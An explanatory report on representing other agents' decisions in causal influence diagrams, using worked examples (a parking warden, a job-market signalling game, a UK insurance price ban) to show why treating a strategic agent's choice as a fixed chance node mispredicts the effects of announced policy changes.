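# Representing other agents' decisions in causal influence diagrams

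## Influence diagrams, games and mechanism nodes

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Each node is a variable that represents an event no agent controls, a choice an agent makes, or the result the agent wants. Arrows into a choice show what the agent knows when choosing, and all other arrows show causal influence. Analysts in business and medicine use influence diagrams to find good decisions. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to predict how an AI system's incentives will shape its behaviour, as Fox, Everitt and colleagues note in *PyCID* (2021), a paper on a software library for drawing and solving such graphs.

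With a single agent, drawing the diagram is fairly straightforward. It is harder when a second agent shares the environment, because the modeller must decide whether that agent's choice is a chance variable with probabilities attached, like the weather, or a decision, which the agent makes for reasons and may change when the reasons change. Two modellers who disagree on this can draw the same arrows, agree on every frequency observed so far, and still make different predictions about what happens when a law, a price or a reward changes.

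### One agent

A small example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows the basic parts of an influence diagram. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U.

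Suppose for a moment that the mouse is a clockwork toy that turns right half the time. Then D, X and U are all chance nodes: the model fixes the distribution of each one given its parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. The graph together with these distributions is a Bayesian network, and the probability of any full outcome is a product with one factor per node:

Pr(d, x, u) = Pr(d) · Pr(x | d) · Pr(u | x)

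An intervention that sets X to the right-hand square is written do(X = right). To work out its effect, a modeller deletes the factor for X, puts the chosen value in its place, and leaves every other factor unchanged. A graph counts as a causal Bayesian network only if this procedure gives the right answer for interventions on any set of its variables. Setting a variable differs from observing it. Someone who sees the toy on the right-hand square can infer that it turned right with probability 0.75. If they instead pick the toy up and put it there, they learn nothing about which way it turned, and the probability stays at one half. A soft intervention replaces a variable's distribution with another distribution instead of a single value. For example, gritting the ice would make the toy slip less often.

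When a live mouse is on the middle square, D becomes a decision node, which has no distribution until the mouse chooses one to raise its expected utility. U is a utility node, a variable whose value the agent tries to make large. With the numbers above, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right.

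Nothing points into D in this graph, so the mouse chooses without observing anything. If it could smell the cheese, the graph would have a node for the smell and an information edge from that node into D. The mouse would then need a decision rule, which is a distribution over its options for each thing it may observe. Fox and colleagues distinguish the node types by what the modeller has to supply. The modeller gives chance and utility nodes distributions from the outset, but gives a decision node only a list of options. Once the agent has picked its rule, that rule serves as the decision node's distribution, and the result is an ordinary causal Bayesian network.

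### Several agents

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is an influence diagram whose decision and utility nodes are divided among several agents. In an invented example, a driver decides whether to buy a parking ticket, B, and a warden decides whether to walk the street, W. Neither sees the other's decision, but both know whether there is a football match that day, M, which happens one day in four. A ticket costs 4 on ordinary days and 8 on match days, and a driver caught without one pays a fine of 20. Walking the street takes time and effort, which lowers the warden's utility by 3, and catching an offender raises it by 10, whatever the fine. The graph has one chance node, M, with information edges into B and W. The driver's utility node has arrows from M, B and W, and the warden's has arrows from B and W.

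The driver's decision rule consists of a probability of buying a ticket on match days and another for ordinary days, and the warden's rule has the same form. The decision rules of all the agents together are a policy profile, π. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, write the resulting distribution over chance variables x, decisions d and utilities u as

Pr^π(x, d, u) = ∏ Pr(v | pa(V)) × ∏ π_D(d | pa(D))

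where pa(·) stands for the values of a variable's parents. The first product runs over the chance and utility variables, and everything in it belongs to the model from the start. The second runs over the decisions, and somebody has to choose everything in it. An agent's expected utility is the sum of the expected values of its utility nodes under this distribution, so it depends on the other agents' rules as well as on its own.

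An agent's best response is a policy (a set of rules for all its decisions) that maximises its expected utility given the other agents' policies. A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if every policy in it is a best response to the others. In the parking example, no equilibrium has both the driver and the warden acting predictably. If the driver always pays, the warden stays indoors. The driver then stops paying, so the warden comes out and the driver starts paying again. In equilibrium, each must be indifferent between their two options. On an ordinary day, the driver is indifferent when 20 times the chance of a patrol equals 4, so the chance is 0.2; on a match day it is 0.4. The warden is indifferent when 10 times the chance of an unpaid car equals 3, so the driver goes without a ticket 30 per cent of the time on both kinds of day.

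This game has exactly one equilibrium, but others have several. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe an agent who threatens retaliation and may be bluffing, and an adversary who may attack. If the adversary attacks and the threat is real, each side loses 1,000. In one equilibrium the threat is real and the adversary holds back, and in another the threat is a bluff and the adversary attacks. The definition of equilibrium doesn't favour either one. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a question about a game with a set, which has an entry for each outcome that is consistent with how the agents choose.

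The arrows in a MAID need only represent statistical dependencies between variables. If the arrows are causal, meaning that every policy profile turns the graph into a causal Bayesian network, the MAID is a causal game, and a modeller can use it to work out the effects of interventions.

### Chance node or decision node

A modeller who wants to predict the driver and has little interest in the warden can make W a chance node and use the warden's past patrol frequencies as its distribution. This leaves a single-agent problem, which is much easier to solve. Although the frequencies may be accurate, a chance node keeps the same distribution in every new situation, whereas a decision node's distribution comes from solving the game and may change when the game does. The patrol frequency of 0.2 on ordinary days is the price of a ticket divided by the fine (4/20). Both numbers describe the driver's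 situation, and the council can change either of them.

People often defend the chance-node drawing by calling the other agent's behaviour exogenous. The word has at least three meanings here.

A variable can be exogenous in three senses. In the first, it has no parents in the graph. M has no parents, but neither does the live mouse's D, which is a decision, so this sense doesn't distinguish chance variables from decisions. The second sense comes from structural causal models, which make every ordinary variable a deterministic function of its parents and a noise term. There, "exogenous" refers to the noise terms, which by convention nobody observes or manipulates. The warden's choice would have a noise term in such a model because she randomises. The noise determines which ordinary days she walks the street, but not that she walks on one ordinary day in five. In the third sense, a variable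 is exogenous if its mechanism, meaning its distribution given its parents, responds to no other mechanism in the model. Football matches are exogenous in this sense because the fixture list doesn't change when the council raises the parking fine. The warden's patrols are not, and drawing another agent's decision as a chance node requires this third kind of exogeneity.

The mistake comes in two forms. The cruder one is to draw W with no parents. Averaged over all days, the warden patrols with probability 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25, so a driver without a ticket expects to lose 5 on any day. In this model the driver always pays on ordinary days, when a ticket costs 4, and never pays on match days, when it costs 8, but the driver in the game does neither. A careful modeller would notice that patrols are more common on match days and add the arrow M → W.

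Even with the arrow added, a modeller can still make the subtler form of the mistake, which is to give W the right parents but a fixed distribution of 0.4 on match days and 0.2 on other days. This diagram is consistent with all the past data. At these patrol frequencies, paying and not paying cost the driver the same on average, so going without a ticket 30 per cent of the time is as good as any other rule. Suppose the council then doubles the fine to 40. If the patrol frequencies stay fixed, going without a ticket on an ordinary day now costs 8 on average, compared with 4 for paying, so the model predicts that everybody pays.

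If the modeller solves the game again, patrols instead fall by half, to 0.2 on match days and 0.1 on ordinary days, and the driver still goes without a ticket 30 per cent of the time. That rate depends on the warden's costs and rewards, which the council did not change. In the chance-node model, the warden keeps patrolling at a cost of 3 each time, even though there is nobody to catch.

### Mechanism nodes

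The two drawings of the street, with W as a decision and with W as a chance node that has the right parents, have exactly the same arrows. They differ in the shape of one node, and the shape gives no information about what the distribution of W depends on. Hammond and colleagues put that information into the graph. They give every variable one more parent, a mechanism node, which sets how the variable depends on its other parents. For a decision D the mechanism node is Π_D, and its value is the decision rule. For any other variable V it is Θ_V, and its value is the set of parameters in V's distribution. Arrows between mechanism nodes are mechanism edges, and they show that one mechanism changes in response to another. The original graph with these nodes and edges added is the mechanised graph. For the mouse it looks like this:

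```
Original edges:      D → X → U
Mechanism to node:   Π_D → D     Θ_X → X     Θ_U → U
Mechanism edges:     Θ_X → Π_D   Θ_U → Π_D
```

Θ_X holds the chance of slipping and Θ_U holds where the cheese is likely to be. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse knows. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.3, so the mouse switches to going left. The edge Θ_U → Π_D represents this dependence. The edge Θ_X → Π_D exists because the mouse would also switch if the ice made it slip more than half the time. No edge runs into Θ_X or Θ_U, because the mouse's plans do not affect the ice or the placement of the cheese. For the clockwork toy, the first two lines of the graph would be the same, with Θ_D in place of Π_D, and the third line would be empty because the toy turns right half the time wherever the cheese is.

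The modeller also has to state an assumption about how a decision rule responds to the other mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues call this assumption a rationality relation. It lists the rules the agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms, and in most applications these are the best responses. The list can contain several rules because an agent may be indifferent between them, as both parties on the parking street are. It can also include rules that are merely good enough, if the modeller thinks the agent does not optimise exactly. Given the relation, some possible edges are unnecessary. A mechanism is strategically relevant to a decision rule if changing the mechanism can change which rule is best, and for agents who play best responses, a graphical test can determine whether this can happen. Kenton and colleagues also distinguish terminal mechanism edges, which run from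 something an agent values for its own sake to the rule the agent uses to pursue it.

In the parking example, the driver's rule Π_B depends on the warden's rule Π_W and on the parameters of the driver's utility, which include the fine. The warden's rule depends on Π_B and on her own costs and rewards. No edge runs from the driver's utility parameters to Π_W, because if the warden knows how often cars go unpaid, the size of the fine makes no difference to her. Doubling the fine affects her patrols only through the driver's rule.

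The mechanism nodes therefore form a cycle, Π_B → Π_W → Π_B. A cycle among the original variables would be an error, because the product formula for the joint distribution requires that no variable be its own ancestor. Mechanism edges, however, describe which decision rules go together, and a solution is a policy profile in which every rule is an acceptable response to the others. When each agent has one decision and plays a best response, the solutions are the Nash equilibria. A cycle can have no solution, as the parking game would if neither side could randomise. It can also have one solution, as that game does, or several, as in the contest over retaliation. Causal models without agents usually exclude cycles to avoid having no solution or several, but a model of a game has to allow them, since many games have more than one equilibrium.

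### Before and after the agents choose

In a game, unlike in a network of chance nodes, the effect of an intervention can depend on which agents know about it. Agents know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose their decision rules, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention comes after the rules are fixed, so no agent can adapt, even if its rule is now a poor one. In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism node and its effects travel along the mechanism edges, while a post-policy intervention acts on an original variable and leaves the mechanisms unchanged. Hammond and colleagues compute the effect of a pre-policy intervention by changing the game and then solving it, and the effect of a post-policy intervention by solving the game and then changing it.

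If the council announces the doubled fine, the change is pre-policy. If it doubles the fine overnight and tells nobody, the change is post-policy. On an ordinary day the results are these:

| | Chance of a patrol | Chance of an unpaid car | Driver's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Fine of 40, nobody told | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Fine of 40, announced, W a decision node | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
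| Fine of 40, announced, W a chance node | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

A modeller can safely draw W as a chance node with its equilibrium frequencies when the change is secret, because the warden's rule cannot respond to it. If the change is announced, this model gets both the patrols and the payments wrong. It happens to get the driver's cost right, so a modeller who checked only the costs would miss the error.

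The distinction depends on what the agents know, and little on when the change happens. A fine increase that takes effect next year counts as pre-policy if the driver and the warden take it into account when they choose their decision rules today. Kenton and colleagues offer a more concrete interpretation for agents that learn by repetition. If the mouse is put on the same grid repeatedly and learns only from earlier rounds, changing the ice in every round is an intervention on the mechanism, because the mouse will learn about the change and adjust. Changing the ice in a single round, after the mouse has settled into its habits, is an intervention on the original variable.

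### The assumption that agents break

Much work on causality assumes that mechanisms are independent of one another. As Kenton and colleagues state it, this means that changing the mechanism of one variable does not change the mechanism of any other, and that knowing one mechanism provides no knowledge of another. In their example, some countries lie higher than others, but altitude affects temperature through the same physics everywhere. The do-operation relies on the first part of the assumption, since it replaces one factor of the joint distribution and keeps the rest.

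A decision rule violates both parts of the assumption. It violates the first because moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule. It violates the second because the rule carries information about the world, which the mouse took into account when choosing it. An observer who learns only that the mouse's rule is to go right can infer that either the ice mostly lets the mouse go where it wants and the cheese is mostly on the right, or the ice mostly reverses the mouse's direction and the cheese is mostly on the left. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the assumption does not hold for an agent's decision rule or for any mechanism strategically relevant to one. They expect methods that rely on the assumption to have trouble wherever agents help generate the data, such as in sociological data and the data that reinforcement-learning agents produce in training.

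Kenton and colleagues point out that the type of a node depends on which other variables the modeller has included. If a real decision is missing from the graph, its children will be classified as decisions, and if a real utility is missing, its parents will be classified as utilities. For example, if the modeller replaces W in the parking graph with a node for whether an unpaid car gets a fine notice, the frequency of notices responds to the driver's rule, so the notice looks like a decision.

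### Where the formalism comes from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams for a single decision-maker in a 1984 paper. The arrows in these diagrams did not have to be causal. Heckerman and Shachter set out to unite decision analysis with causal modelling in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), which gave causal influence diagrams their name. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), they defined cause relative to a set of decisions. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), their main condition for a causal diagram is that any variable a decision affects must be a descendant of that decision. Philip Dawid added parameter nodes to causal graphs in 2002. He acknowledged that these nodes might be linked but did not pursue the idea. His *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) still recommends graphs with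 extra, non-random nodes for interventions as the cleanest way to represent a causal problem.

Koller and Milch (2003) separately extended influence diagrams to games in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, which defined MAIDs and strategic relevance. Their motive was computational. In an earlier version, they complained that the amount of computation needed to find equilibria in large games had limited the practical use of game theory. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, extended MAIDs to stricter notions of equilibrium but did not make them causal. Their 2023 paper made the arrows causal and added the edges between mechanisms that Dawid had left out.

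## A worker, a firm and a university lottery

The parking warden responded to the driver's rule because that rule determined how often a patrol caught anyone. An agent can also respond to another agent's rule because of what the other's choices reveal. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job-market game. In his doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) describes the game as a variation on Michael Spence's job-market signalling game.

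A worker is either hard-working or lazy and would like a job at a firm. The worker knows their own temperament, T, and decides whether to go to university, E. The firm prefers hard workers, but its automated hiring system decides whether to offer a job, H, based only on the applicant's education. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. University lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard-working person and by 2 for a lazy person, because lazy people suffer more from three years of studying. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it turns a hard worker away. The table gives the worker's payoff first and the firm's second.

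| | Job offer | No job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The graph has information edges T → E and E → H. The worker's utility node, U1, has arrows from T, E and H, and the firm's, U2, has arrows from T and H only. There is no arrow T → H because the hiring system cannot observe temperament, and no arrow E → U2 because a degree can matter to the firm only as evidence of temperament.

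### Three kinds of equilibrium

Suppose the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability μ. Hiring is then worth 3μ − 2(1 − μ) = 5μ − 2 to the firm, and rejecting is worth −μ. The firm hires if μ is above 1/3, rejects if it is below, and is indifferent at 1/3. In the worked examples, half of all workers are hard-working, so the firm would hire an applicant it knew nothing about.

The worker cares about how much a degree improves the chance of a job. If the firm hires a graduate with probability a and a non-graduate with probability b, a hard-working person gains from university when 5(a − b) is more than 1, and a lazy person when it is more than 2. So if lazy people are willing to go, hard-working people strictly prefer to go, which leaves only a few cases to check.

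In the no-university equilibria, nobody goes to university, so half of all non-graduates are hard-working. The firm hires every non-graduate, so the worker gets 5 and has no reason to go, whatever the value of a. The firm can have any rule for graduates, since it never meets one.

In the all-university equilibria, everybody goes to university, so half of all graduates are hard-working, and the firm hires every graduate. Lazy people go only if 5(1 − b) is at least 2, so b can be anything from 0 to 3/5. The worker gets 5 from the job and loses 1.5 on average by going to university, which leaves 3.5.

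With these payoffs, there is no equilibrium in which hard-working people go to university, lazy people stay away, and a degree therefore reveals temperament perfectly. If there were, the firm would hire all graduates and nobody else, so a lazy person could get 3 by going instead of 0 by staying away. Going to university would have to lower a lazy person's payoff by at least 5 to keep them out.

A weaker kind of separation can be an equilibrium. Suppose no lazy people go to university, but some hard-working people do. Every graduate is then hard-working, so a = 1. Hard-working people split only if they are indifferent, which requires b = 4/5. The firm must then randomise over non-graduates, which it does only if it is indifferent too, so exactly one third of them must be hard-working. This holds when half of the hard-working people go to university, because a quarter of all workers are then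 hard-working non-graduates and half are lazy non-graduates. In this half-and-half equilibrium, the worker gets 4, whatever their temperament.

The remaining possibility is that all hard-working people go to university and only some lazy people do. The firm would then hire every graduate and no non-graduates, so all lazy people would want to go, and this is not an equilibrium. The three kinds of equilibrium above are therefore the only ones, and they match Hammond and colleagues' list. The firm's expected payoff is 0.5 in all of them (own numbers). Even in the half-and-half equilibrium, where degrees carry some information, the firm earns no more than it would by hiring everyone.

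### An announced lottery for university places

Suppose the government starts allocating university places by lottery. Half of all workers must attend and the other half cannot, regardless of temperament. The firm learns of this before it decides how its hiring system will work, so the lottery is a pre-policy intervention. Hammond and colleagues model it by replacing the worker's decision rule with a coin toss and letting the firm choose a best response.

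Under the lottery, half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates are hard-working. Both shares are above 1/3, so the firm ignores education and hires everyone. The worker always gets the job and pays for university half the time, so their expected utility is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. The original game had several equilibria, but here there is only one answer because the coin toss fixes the worker's rule and the firm has a single best response to it.

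The lottery leaves the average worker 0.75 worse off if it replaces the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university. If it replaces the one in which everybody goes, the average worker is 0.75 better off, because half of all workers no longer pay for a degree that did nothing to distinguish them.

### The same lottery with the firm as a chance node

A modeller might draw H as a chance node with the right parent, E, estimate from past records how often the firm hires graduates and non-graduates, and keep using those frequencies under the lottery. Hammond and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the chance-node forecasts here are this report's own, calculated from their payoffs.

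According to the records from the half-and-half equilibrium, the firm hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. A worker whom the lottery sends to university expects a payoff of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and one whom it keeps out expects 4. The forecast is the average of the two, 3.75.

In the all-university equilibria, the records contain no non-graduates, so they don't show how the firm would treat them. The modeller may assume that a firm which has only ever hired graduates will not hire anyone else, and set b to 0. This gives a forecast of 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.75. However, the firm's rule for non-graduates could have had any b up to 3/5, and the highest value would give 3.25. Similarly, the records from the no-university equilibria contain no graduates.

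| Equilibrium before the lottery | Worker's utility before | After, solved as a game | After, firm as a chance node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No university | 5 | 4.25 | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| Half and half | 4 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| All university | 3.5 | 4.25 | 1.75 to 3.25 |

In the last two rows, the chance-node model gets the size of the effect wrong and also predicts that the lottery will hurt workers when it will help them. No permissible value of b corrects the direction. With b at 0, the model predicts that the average worker's utility will fall by half, but in the game it rises by more than a fifth.

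The chance-node model wrongly has the firm reject some of the people the lottery keeps out of university, when it would do better to hire them. In the half-and-half equilibrium, only a third of non-graduates were hard-working, so the firm lost nothing by rejecting some of them. Under the lottery, half are hard-working, so hiring a non-graduate is worth 0.5 to the firm on average, while rejecting one is worth −0.5. In economics, the Lucas critique is a warning against this kind of error, in which the effects of a new policy are predicted from behaviour under an old one.

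The top row is easier to get right. A modeller who guesses that the firm would hire any graduate who turned up gets the right answer, 4.25, but nothing in the records supports that guess over any other.

### University by force, without the firm's knowledge

Hammond and colleagues also ask what happens to a worker who is forced to go to university without the firm's knowledge. This is a post-policy intervention, do(E = university). The hiring system keeps its existing rule, so a modeller can correctly draw H as a chance node with that rule. In the half-and-half and all-university equilibria, the firm hires every graduate, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

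In the no-university equilibria, the firm hires a graduate with probability a, so the worker's expected utility is 5a − 1.5. Hammond and colleagues give the answer to this query as the set containing −3/2 and 7/2, which are the values for a = 0 and a = 1, and Fox repeats this answer. But their own definition requires a value for every equilibrium, and a can be any number from 0 to 1, so the full answer is the interval from −3/2 to 7/2. The two printed values omit, for example, an expected utility of 1, which the worker gets if the firm would hire half of all graduates.

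The fixed distribution is also right for a lottery that the firm doesn't know about. The last column of the table then gives the correct answers until the firm finds out and changes its hiring system. The same lottery therefore requires a different drawing of the firm after that change.

Fox solves the game in stages to extend the method to changes that only some agents see. He first fixes the rules of the agents who will not see the change, and the others then respond to it. In one of his examples, a worker has another job offer that the firm doesn't know about.

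In an example with this report's own numbers, suppose everybody currently goes to university, and the worker then secretly gets an outside offer worth 4.5, open to them with or without a degree. University now gives the worker a payoff of at most 4, so they don't go. The firm still hires non-graduates with probability b, so the worker's expected payoff is between 4.5 and 4.8. A single-agent diagram with E as a decision node and H as a chance node gets this right. If everyone knew that all workers had such an offer, nobody would go to university, the firm would hire every non-graduate, and the worker would get 5.

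### Why a query can have several answers

The game so far has used best responses as its rationality relation. Any relation the modeller picks must always leave the agent at least one rule to adopt.

A policy profile is a rational outcome if the relation allows every rule in it, given the others. Each rational outcome gives a single answer to a query, so the game as a whole gives a set:

Pr^R(x_I) = { Pr^π(x_I) : π is a rational outcome of the game after I }

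Here I is the intervention and x is the event of interest.

Observing that a worker went to university rules out the no-university equilibria and leaves two possible values for the worker's expected utility, 4 and 3.5. The 4 comes from the half-and-half equilibrium, where only hard-working people go. Forcing a worker to go gives 3.5 in that equilibrium, because forced attendance is not evidence of temperament.

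Observing and intervening also differ for decision rules. If a modeller learns that the worker's rule is always to go to university, only the all-university equilibria remain, and the answer is 3.5. If they learn that the worker decides by tossing a coin regardless of temperament, no equilibria remain, because none contains that rule. Imposing the coin toss from outside gives 4.25, as in the lottery.

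Hammond and colleagues suggest several ways to use a set of answers. A modeller can report the bounds of the set, ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium or only in some, or put probabilities on the equilibria. The modeller can conclude that workers will get 4.25 under the announced lottery without any further assumption, but concluding that the lottery will make them better off requires an assumption about which equilibrium they are in now. A chance node with a full set of probabilities always gives a single number, but to fill in those probabilities the modeller must already have chosen one rule for the firm, either by fitting past records or by judgement.

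The choice of rationality relation also affects the worker's expected utility. Suppose the firm accepts any rule whose expected payoff is within 0.05 of the best it can get (this report's own numbers). Under the lottery, each rejection lowers the firm's payoff by 1 compared with hiring, so the firm may reject up to one applicant in twenty. Each rejection lowers the worker's utility by 5, so the worker's expected utility can now be anything from 4 to 4.25.

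### Which changes reach the firm's rule

Drawing the other agent's decision as a chance node gives wrong results when a change affects that agent's decision rule. The graphical test for strategic relevance can often rule out such an effect. Koller and Milch's version of the test, s-reachability, uses d-separation, a general method for reading independence off a graph.

Two nodes are d-separated, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked. A known variable blocks a path if it sits in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless B or one of its descendants is known. For example, suppose talent and family connections are unrelated in the population, but either can get an actor a part. Learning that an actor with no talent got the part then suggests that the actor has connections.

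To test whether the rule for a decision D′ is relevant to the rule for D, the modeller adds a mechanism node Π_D′ with an arrow into D′. The rule for D′ is relevant unless D and its parents d-separate Π_D′ from every utility node that belongs to D's agent and is a descendant of D.

For the firm, D is H and the known variables are H and E. The path from the worker's rule to the firm's utility is

Π_E → E ← T → U2

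E is a collider on this path, and the firm knows its value, so the path is open. The worker's rule matters to the firm because education is evidence of temperament, and the rule determines how strong that evidence is. A degree shows that an applicant is hard-working if only hard-working people go to university, but it is no evidence of temperament if places are assigned by lottery. The lottery changes the worker's rule, Π_E, which affects the firm's rule, Π_H, through the mechanism edge Π_E → Π_H.

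The path in the other direction is Π_H → H → U1. The worker knows T and E but not H, so this path is open too, and the two rules form a cycle. To decide whether a degree is worth its cost, the worker needs to know how the firm treats graduates and non-graduates.

Koller and Milch defined relevance for decision rules only. Hammond and colleagues extend the test to the parameters of the other variables:

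| Mechanism | Relevant to the worker's rule, Π_E? | Relevant to the firm's rule, Π_H? |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent's rule | Yes | Yes |
| Θ_T, the share of hard workers | No, but yes for best responses | Yes |
| Θ_U1, the worker's payoffs | Yes | No |
| Θ_U2, the firm's payoffs | No | Yes |

The share of hard workers is relevant to the firm because the path Θ_T → T → U2 is open when the firm knows only E and H. The worker's payoffs are not relevant to the firm, because every path from Θ_U1 to U2 passes through U1, a collider that has no descendants and whose value the firm doesn't know. The firm's payoffs are irrelevant to the worker for the same reason. Each agent's own payoffs are directly relevant to its decision rule.

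A fixed distribution can be unsafe even without a direct edge, if there is a longer path. The worker's payoffs have no edge to Π_H, but they affect Π_E, which has an edge to Π_H. If university lowered a lazy person's payoff by 6 instead of 2 (this report's numbers), an equilibrium in which only hard-working people go would become possible, and in it the firm would never hire a non-graduate. An edge shows only that a change could matter for some payoffs and probabilities.

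The two notions of relevance differ in the entry for Θ_T and the worker's rule. Θ_T is not relevant under Koller and Milch's test, because the worker already knows their own temperament, so T blocks the path and how common that temperament is makes no difference. For best responses, Hammond and colleagues add a second condition that also makes a mechanism relevant if it is not d-separated from the decision's parents when nothing is known. Θ_T meets this condition because it points into T, which is a parent of E.

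The second condition is needed because a best response only has to be good in situations that occur. Suppose the firm hires all graduates and nobody else. Hard-working and lazy people then both do best to go to university. But if everyone were hard-working, a rule under which only hard-working people go to university would also be a best response, because the part about lazy people would never apply. If some workers are lazy, they miss out on a job by following this rule, so it is no longer a best response. The set of best responses has changed, although the best choice for each temperament has not. Koller and Milch's relevance corresponds to a stricter standard, related to subgame perfection in game theory, under which choices must be good even in situations that never arise.

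The difference affects when a chance node is safe. Suppose the firm now interviews applicants and sees their temperament, which adds the edge T → H (own numbers). Observing T blocks the path from Π_E to U2, so the worker's rule is irrelevant to the firm by Koller and Milch's test. A firm that chooses well in every situation hires hard workers and rejects lazy ones, whether or not they have a degree. Under the announced lottery, the average worker gets 0.5 × 5 − 0.75 = 1.75, and a chance node with the firm's existing rule gives the same answer.

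The best-response test still gives an edge from the worker's rule to the firm's, because E is a parent of H. If nobody went to university before the lottery, the firm's old rule could have rejected hard-working graduates without the firm doing any worse. The firm would drop that rule once the lottery produced such graduates, but a chance node would keep it. It is therefore safe to draw the interviewing firm as a chance node only if its old rule was already a good one for kinds of applicants it had never seen.

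## A regulator changes the rules for insurance prices

For years, British insurers offered new home and motor customers a low first price and raised it each time they renewed. Loyal customers paid more than new ones, and anyone who wanted a good price had to switch or haggle every year. In January 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these markets, banned insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. Hammond and colleagues model a version of this ban as a causal game, using figures from the UK home insurance market between 2013 and 2018.

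### Two insurers and a customer

The game has three agents, two insurers and a customer. The customer already has a policy with one of the insurers (C) and is either savvy or inert (T). Both insurers know C but not T. They quote prices D1 and D2 at the same time, and the customer then buys from one of them or leaves the market (D3).

```
Chance nodes:        C, T
Information edges:   C → D1     C → D2     C, T, D1, D2 → D3
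Edges to utilities:  D1, D3 → U1     D2, D3 → U2
                     C, T, D1, D2, D3 → U3
```

A policy costs an insurer £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer. Switching costs a savvy customer £38 in time and trouble, and inert customers never switch. In the data, 72 per cent of customers are savvy. Hammond and colleagues assume that 60 per cent start with the first insurer. They use trembling-hand perfect equilibrium as the rationality relation. This is a stricter form of Nash equilibrium in which each decision rule must still be a best response if the other agents occasionally make mistakes.

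Before the ban, each insurer quotes £206 to its rival's customers and £244 to its own. A savvy customer who switches pays £206 and goes to trouble equivalent to £38, so £244 is the most an insurer can charge without losing its savvy customers. Every customer has a utility of 296 − 244 = 52.

The insurers learn of the ban before they set their prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. Unlike the university lottery, which imposed a rule on the worker, the ban only narrows the insurers' options to rules that don't depend on C. It removes the edges C → D1 and C → D2 from the graph, and both insurers choose again. In the paper's solution, the first insurer now charges everybody £288 and the second charges everybody £250.

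| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Price for customers who switch | £206 | £250 |
| Price for customers who renew | £244 | £250 or £288 |
| Customers who switch, averaged over outcomes | 36% | 21.6% |
| Customer's average utility | 52 | 23.2 |

The paper prints the last figure as 23.12, but the correct value from its prices is 23.2. The FCA had expected that fewer customers would switch, that switchers would pay more, that renewing customers would pay less, and that customers would gain on average. In the model, the first two predictions hold but the last two do not. An insurer that wants to attract new customers must now cut its price for everyone, including the inert customers who would have stayed anyway, so it has less reason to compete. Hammond and colleagues find that customers gain £20 on average if the regulator also removes the cost of switching.

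These figures need some caution because the prices after the ban are not an equilibrium. At £288 and £250, the first insurer's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they leave, the first insurer would do better to charge £287 and keep them, and if they stay, the second would do better to charge £249 and win them. The prices with free switching are not an equilibrium either, and neither are the outcomes before the ban in which savvy customers switch.

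The warning about customers still holds, however (the numbers here are this report's own). Under the ban, either insurer can charge £243 and keep all its customers unless its rival sells below cost, so in any equilibrium the insurers together make at least £37 per customer. A sale creates at most 296 − 206 = £90 of value. That leaves the average customer with at most £53, compared with £52 before, so the ban alone can make customers better off by at most £1 on average.

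### The forecast with fixed prices

Hammond and colleagues do not work out what happens when the insurers' prices are modelled as chance nodes, so the forecasts here are this report's own. The old records show how each insurer's quote depended on C. The ban forbids that dependence, so a modeller has to decide which part of the old behaviour to keep.

One option is to keep each insurer's average quote. The first insurer quoted £244 to 60 per cent of customers and £206 to the rest, an average of £228.80. The second insurer's average was £221.20. At these prices nobody switches, and the average customer gains £18.24. Another option is to keep the price for new customers at £206 and lower renewal prices to match, which the ban seems to require. Each customer then gains £38.

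Both forecasts predict a gain for customers that is impossible in the game. They hold the £206 quote fixed, but an insurer offered it only because it could charge its existing customers more. Once the insurer must give renewing customers the same discount as new ones, it has a reason to withdraw the offer.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made the same objection to the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These models have the form

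y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x contains the policy variables and other outside influences, ε is random noise, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, an economist uses a different path for x under each and keeps F and θ fixed. But F and θ summarise the decision rules of households and firms, who chose those rules based on how they expected x to behave. If a new policy changes how x behaves, they have reason to choose different rules. Lucas concludes that θ is a function of the policy. In a mechanised graph, this dependence is a mechanism edge from the policy to the decision rules.

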